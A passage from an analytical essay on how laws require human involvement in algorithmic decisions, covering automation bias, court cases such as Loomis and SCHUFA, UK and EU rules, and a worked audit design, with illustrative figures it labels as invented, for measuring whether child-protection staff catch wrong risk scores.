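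In the successful Colorado trial, teams made decisions both with and without the score, so the trial did not test the effect of deciding as a group. Grimon and Mills report that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, but the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so other differences between the teams could explain this. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so deciding as a group does not reliably prevent it.

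### What the law asks of the person

Laws usually require human involvement without specifying how much attention the person must give. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is a leading American case on discretion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of rearrest, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and the score came with a list of known concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have given the same sentence without the score.

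Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing if it may never change a sentence. The contradiction is less serious if the court meant only that a score may not settle a sentence alone, because the score could then still tip a close case. But a judge who has already seen the score can't easily know what sentence they would have chosen without it. The list of concerns is also a weak protection, because instructions do little to prevent automation bias.

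Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affects them. Read literally, the rule would not apply if an official clicked "accept" on each recommendation.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

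The ruling could apply to scores in welfare or hiring if officials rely on them as heavily as the banks did. Judging that reliance by how often officials agree with the scores would be risky, since people can agree with a score that did not influence them. It could also reward pointless overrides. If a tool is right in 90 percent of cases and managers make staff override 20 percent of its recommendations to show their independence, at least half of those overrides will be wrong, and the final decisions can't be more accurate than the tool.

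Britain now uses a different test, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this test by replacing Article 22 of the UK's version of the regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

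According to a legal guide published by Chambers, human involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must have the authority to change the decision and be able to influence it before it takes effect. Authority is much easier to prove than attention, because an official may have full power to reject a recommendation and never open the file. The data protection regulator reports in its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) that organisations have applied meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its consultation on new guidance closed in May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year.

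Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing attention directly. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, welfare and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

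### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Green argues that such rules rely on an ability most people don't have. He cites evidence that people defer to wrong advice, override good advice and give extra weight to the factors a score emphasises. Explanations have not reliably helped, as the experiment with hospital clinicians also found. He adds that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, a harder task than making the predictions themselves.

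Green also thinks the rules do harm, because they make poor tools seem safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to use an unreliable system.

Some later evidence supports Green. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. But the Colorado trial is a strong counterexample, because harm to children fell when teams could see the score and remained free to disagree with it. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the workers had information the tool lacked and knew what went into the score. Green also acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which screeners overrode many faulty scores.

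These cases also point to a gap in his argument about difficulty. A screener does not have to predict foster care better than the software, and may only have to notice that the caller described a fresh injury that was not in the software's data. Noticing the injury is often easier than making the whole prediction, as long as the screener is still listening to the caller.

When a tool ignores something essential, Green proposes adding it to the tool or no longer using the tool. But a more complete score can give staff less reason to examine the case, and the Colorado tool worked well with a large omission that everyone knew about.

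Green wants an agency to justify the software in writing, show evidence that the planned human checks work, and obtain public approval before using it. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he asks agencies to produce, so it does not weaken his proposal. It also shows that some agencies could meet his standard.

### A worked audit

An agency can measure how well its own staff catch wrong scores. Say a child protection agency takes 400 closed reports for which a panel has agreed on the right decision. Half are serious reports that a team should investigate, and half are harmless ones it should close. Within each half, the agency pairs the most similar reports and tosses a coin to choose which one in each pair gets a wrong score. The 100 serious reports chosen get a low score, and the 100 harmless ones get a high score. The other 200 show no score.

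The agency then changes the names and dates and adds the reports to the ordinary queue over several months. Staff know that audits happen but not which reports are part of one, and the software cancels any resulting visit. Spreading the reports out keeps wrong scores rare. If half the scores in a session were wrong, staff would soon stop trusting any of them. The results in the table are invented.

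| Right decisions | No score | Wrong score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports, score too low | 80 of 100 | 62 of 100 | −18 points |
| Harmless reports, score too high | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 | −4 points |
| All | 150 of 200 (75%) | 128 of 200 (64%) | −11 points |

The agency needs the comparison group to measure the effect of the scores. Staff who saw wrong scores got 36 percent of the reports wrong, but staff who saw no score also got 25 percent wrong. The wrong scores therefore lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. For serious reports alone, the loss was 18 points (interval about 6 to 30). The result for harmless reports is too uncertain to show whether high scores misled anyone. All these intervals would be wider if a few people made most of the decisions.

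Computer logs can help explain why staff make fewer correct decisions after seeing a low score. In each serious report, the panel marks the record that best shows the danger, and the logs show whether staff opened it. Without a score, staff might open that record in 90 of 100 serious reports and make the right decision in 80 of those 90. If staff who see a low score open it in only 70 reports and get 62 of those right, they judge the record about as well as before but open it less often, which points to effort saving or complacency. If they open it in 90 reports and still get only 62 right, they read the evidence but give it too little weight, which points to anchoring.

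The agency also has to set the loss against the benefit of correct scores. It could add another 200 closed reports with correct scores and find, for example, that staff get 83 percent right, eight points more than without a score. If the tool is wrong about one case in ten, the average effect on accuracy is

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 11 = 6.1 points

The tool is then worth keeping if the agency considers both kinds of error equally bad. If it considers a missed child much worse than a needless visit, it should separately calculate the effect on serious reports, where the loss from a wrong score was larger.

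The 600 reports would take about 100 hours of team time at ten minutes each. The audit probably also understates the effect a low score can have, because staff cannot ask the caller another question once a report is closed.

The same method can test the safeguards supported only by indirect evidence. The agency could randomly assign half its teams to write reasons for accepting scores as well as for overriding them, then compare how many wrong scores each half corrects. It should repeat the audit after a year or two, when some staff will never have worked without the score.
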